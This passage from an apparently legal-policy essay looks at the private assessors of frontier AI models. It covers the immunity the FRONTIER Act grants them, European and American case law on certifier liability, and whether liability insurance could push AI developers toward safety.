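The FRONTIER Act stays in the first two rows, because an IVO can only propose methods and report dangers. Clark and Hadfield's private regulators, which could impose fines and revoke a company's licence to operate, would fall in the third row at best. Congress could keep most of their design by having the regulator recommend a penalty and an official impose it. Enforcement would be somewhat slower, but an elected government would remain responsible for the decision.

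Letting an IVO choose its test method is less clearly safe legally when the target is vague, because the method may then determine how much risk the public has to accept. In 2021 the Fifth Circuit upheld a federal rule that required states to have certain health-care payments certified by actuaries who followed a private board's professional standards. The government had reviewed those standards and kept the power to approve the contracts, but three Supreme Court justices still worried that a private group had in effect written a legal requirement. An agency that approves an IVO's tests without understanding them would invite the same objection, even if it formally had the final say.

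An inspector owned jointly by AI developers, like INPO in the nuclear industry, would raise a further problem if it could keep newcomers off the market, because developers would then be regulating their competitors, much as the large coal producers did. California's IVOs raise few of these concerns because they can't give orders to anyone.

### When victims can sue the assessor

Legislators have three basic ways to deal with a dangerous product that a private regulator has passed.

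| Rule | Whom the victims can sue | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator is liable for carelessness | The company and the regulator | Good assessors may refuse the work |
| The regulator is immune | The company | Carelessness costs the regulator little |
| Certification protects the company | At most the regulator | The company has less reason to do more than the certificate requires |

European courts have slowly moved towards holding private certifiers liable for carelessness. A German patient who had received PIP's faulty breast implants sued TÜV Rheinland, the notified body that had certified PIP's quality system. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that whether patients could claim depended on national law, and the German courts rejected the case because TÜV Rheinland had not broken its duties. In 2020 Germany's highest civil court ruled in another case that the rules on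 notified bodies exist partly to protect patients, so a careless notified body can owe them compensation. In 2021, more than a decade after French inspectors stopped sales of the implants, a Paris appeals court found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

Ship inspectors have tried a different defence, claiming the immunity of the countries they work for. In 2006 a Panamanian ferry certified by the inspection company RINA sank in the Red Sea, and about a thousand people died. Survivors and relatives sued RINA in Genoa. RINA replied that it had acted for Panama, which an Italian court could not judge. In 2020 the Court of Justice ruled that this defence failed if RINA had not exercised public powers. RINA checked ships against fixed rules for a fee, and a ship could not sail without its certificate because Panama's law required one. The ruling let the case continue without deciding whether RINA had been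 careless.

The reasoning fits the American cases well. An assessor that only reports on a product is less likely to be exercising public power, so it has a weaker claim to the state's immunity. One that can issue binding orders has a better claim, but American courts are more likely to find those orders unconstitutional.

Liability can cost an assessor a great deal. After the Erika oil spill, French courts convicted the ship's assessor, RINA, of causing pollution through carelessness and held it jointly liable with others for about €200 million. But in 2012 an American appeals court rejected Spain's claim against the American Bureau of Shipping over the Prestige oil spill because Spain had not shown that the bureau was reckless.

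American law doesn't give private certifiers general immunity. In 1969 a California court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. California's SB 813 adds no immunity for independent verification organizations (IVOs), so victims could try a similar claim against one.

### The FRONTIER Act's immunity

The U.S. House bill, by contrast, protects licensed IVOs from being sued under federal or state law if a catastrophic risk materialises from a model they assessed. The only exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury.

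The exception is very narrow. The bill borrows its definition from a law that protects makers of emergency vaccines and treatments. It applies only if the IVO acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knew that it had no justification, and ignored a risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit. Victims need "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases, and they can't demand the IVO's internal documents until it has had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case. An IVO would almost certainly be protected from liability if it asked 500 easy questions because hard ones cost more, or even if it deliberately faked its results and the model then destroyed $2 billion of property but injured nobody.

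The bill forbids IVOs from lying about anything material in their reports, but its fines apply only to developers. An IVO that lied could lose its licence and might also be prosecuted under general laws against deceiving the government.

There is a good case for giving IVOs some protection from liability. Suppose an IVO earns $10 million a year from assessing a model that could cause a trillion-dollar disaster. If a court held it responsible for 1% of the loss, it would owe $10 billion, or a thousand years of fees. A large accounting firm with a valuable business to lose would refuse the job. A new firm with $5 million in the bank might accept, because it could go bankrupt and leave the rest unpaid. Unlimited liability could therefore fill the market with the assessors least able to compensate anyone. In 1931 the American judge Benjamin Cardozo gave a similar reason for shielding accountants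 from liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

But a much smaller liability could make carelessness unprofitable. In an earlier example, leniency earned a private regulator $10 million over five years, while the threat of losing its licence cost it only $5.5 million on average. If the regulator also had to pay $50 million when its carelessness led to a disaster, a 14% chance of a disaster in five years would add about $7 million to that average cost. The total would be about $12.5 million, more than the regulator gained from leniency. This assumes that courts can recognise carelessness and that the regulator has the money or insurance to cover the claim.

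EU law on ship inspection provides for limited liability of this kind. When a court makes a government pay for an accident that a classification society caused, the government can recover the money from the society. It can recover the full amount if the society was grossly negligent. For ordinary negligence, it may agree to a limit of at least €4 million for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property damage. Congress could replace the FRONTIER Act's immunity with liability up to a higher limit and require IVOs to carry enough insurance to cover it. Notified bodies under the EU's AI Act already need liability insurance in most cases.

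The immunity is also oddly limited to catastrophic risks, so an IVO would be immune after a $2 billion cyberattack but perhaps not after a $500 million one. The clause names only IVOs. A specialist firm that an IVO hires to test for biological weapons takes on the IVO's duties, but the bill doesn't clearly give it the same immunity.

The government that licensed the IVO probably wouldn't pay either. After a fire on a Boeing 707 killed more than 120 people in 1973, relatives and the airline argued that the FAA had certified the aircraft carelessly. The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that they couldn't sue over the agency's decision to rely on manufacturers and only spot-check their work. If an IVO misses a danger, the developer may be the only party that the people harmed can sue. They could still bring that claim because the bill leaves general state liability law in place.

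### A certificate as a defence

The first version of SB 813 would have removed much of that claim by giving certified developers a defence against lawsuits. Hyperdimensional's *Putting Private Governance into Action* describes Dean Ball's similar scheme, which a developer could leave at any time, losing only its legal protection. Ball considers lawsuits a serious danger to anyone working at the frontier of AI. A developer facing many unpredictable suits might well accept closer supervision in exchange for certainty.

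Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, objects that such a shield gives developers less reason to prevent harm beyond what certifiers require. Suppose a $1 million safeguard would prevent $20 million of expected harm, but no certifier requires it. A developer that has to compensate victims should buy the safeguard, while a fully protected one saves $1 million by leaving it out. The certifier's omissions then matter far more, because no court will examine them.

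California's final rule, that an audit is relevant but not conclusive in court, is a sensible compromise. The company can tell the jury about the audit, and the victim can reply that the audit did not address the fault that caused the injury. GovBuddy's copy of the law refers to the fact of the audit, not its result, so a company could also mention an audit that went badly. That would be unwise, because the report might prove that the company knew about the danger.

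### Making the assessor bear the loss

Weil would make AI developers carry liability insurance and let the insurer do the private regulator's job. An IVO collects the same fee whether its verdict is right or wrong, but an insurer that underestimates a danger has to pay the claims. Weil's historical model is Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical products in 1894 with backing from fire insurers. The insurers wanted accurate tests because they lost money when buildings burned.

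An insurer would assess what a model can do and how widely the developer offers it, hire specialists to test the model, and set a yearly premium. It could refuse cover until the developer fixed a fault, and could reassess the risk when the developer began a major training run or released a model for anyone to download. The government would set the minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay claims.

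Suppose a developer has $10 billion of insurance cover and a 1% chance each year of causing that much damage (these figures are invented). The insurer's expected claims are $100 million a year. A safeguard that halved the chance would cut them by $50 million, and if the premium fell by the same amount, the developer would spend $20 million on the safeguard without being ordered to.

Insurance works only if the developer would otherwise have to pay for the harm. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a set of comments to California's advisers, Weil and Arnold (2025) write, "Insurance likely will not work without liability". A law that protected certified developers from lawsuits would leave their insurers with little to pay, and so little reason to worry about harm. Premiums would also not reflect any harm that victims couldn't trace to a particular model, such as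 an attack by someone who had used several.

### Losses no insurer can pay

Suppose the same developer has a 0.2% chance each year of causing a trillion-dollar disaster, and a $50 million safeguard would halve it. Society would gain $1 billion a year on average. But the insurer never pays more than $10 billion, so it would save only $10 million, and the premium would give the developer no reason to buy the safeguard.

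Weil accepts that premiums will barely reflect such disasters and, for comparison, puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Developers could share the losses, as reactor owners must under the Price-Anderson Act, but that law spreads the cost over more than 90 reactors. If five AI developers each contributed $20 billion, the $100 billion total would cover about 0.6% of a loss the size of COVID-19's, and a disaster that large might ruin the developers before they paid.

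Trout (2024) proposes that the government cover AI disasters and charge developers a fee based on their risk, but concedes that governments couldn't pay for an existential catastrophe either. Investors could take on some of the loss by buying bonds that lose value after a disaster. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes using an independent safety index, which it compares to a credit rating, to set the interest rate each developer pays on these bonds. Both ideas still need a trustworthy tester, and the record of credit ratings is not encouraging.

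Weil also suggests that courts punish near misses with damages that reflect the disaster a developer almost caused. This would let the law act before a catastrophe. Some states, including California, don't let insurers cover punitive damages, so developers there would pay them directly rather than through higher premiums. Weil argues that precautions against ordinary losses, such as better security and containment, mostly reduce extreme risks too. That seems right for cyberattacks but less so for biological weapons, where a developer could have an excellent record on everyday claims and still have a dangerously weak filter.

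### Thin data and cheap policies

Insurers have covered new technologies with little data, including satellite launches with no history of losses and commercial reactors before any had melted down. An insurer that can't judge a model can charge more to cover it, which rewards developers for letting outsiders examine it. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, points out that the federal government already makes insurers estimate the cost of hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for AI. The exercise would be much more useful for estimating how much a disaster might cost than how likely it is.

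So far many insurers have preferred to avoid AI risks. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators to let them limit their cover for mistakes by AI systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers often can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. It adds that insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and that insurers never developed a good way to verify customers' security. They learned to price the risk without doing much to reduce it. Weil's insurers would need the same access to developers' systems that the FRONTIER Act gives IVOs.

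Insurers also compete for clients, and a developer will prefer a cheap policy with few conditions. Weil replies that an insurer that charges too little loses money. For rare disasters, however, the loss may come long after the sale. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing a $1 billion claim, so a fair annual premium is at least $20 million. An insurer that charges $10 million has a 90% chance of going five years without a claim. It will look well run and win clients from more careful rivals, and its managers may have collected their bonuses and left before the claim arrives.

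Before 2008, American bond insurers staked their own capital on guarantees of securities backed by home loans, so they had a reason to judge the risk accurately. They still badly underestimated how many loans would fail together, and the parent company of Ambac, one of the largest insurers, went bankrupt in 2010.

Developers could reduce this competition by owning a single insurer together. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes such a mutual insurer, which would enforce standards and have members review one another's incidents. If the law required every developer to join, none could threaten to leave for a cheaper rival. But the members would control their own supervisor, and they might all prefer low premiums.

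### A price is not a limit

The government would need some AI expertise to oversee insurers. Weil says it would not, because it would only set a minimum amount of cover and check solvency. But to know whether an insurer has enough capital, officials need some idea of how likely its clients are to cause a disaster and whether several might do so at once. If they accept the insurer's own estimate, an insurer that underestimates the danger will also look solvent.

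A minimum amount of insurance cover determines how much money will be available after a disaster, but it doesn't limit how likely the disaster may be, as a safety target would. A developer that expected to earn $20 billion from a dangerous model could pay a $500 million premium and release it. That may be acceptable for ordinary business losses, because the victims are compensated, but compensation can't make it acceptable to take a large risk with thousands of lives.

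Insurance could therefore replace much of an IVO's work on harms that are frequent enough for insurers to price and small enough for them to cover, such as faulty medical software or most cyberattacks. For the catastrophes in the FRONTIER Act, Weil would keep public oversight, require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, and hold them accountable for false ones. Those assessments would help a government decide whether a model was safe enough to release, but the government would still have to set the level of safety required.
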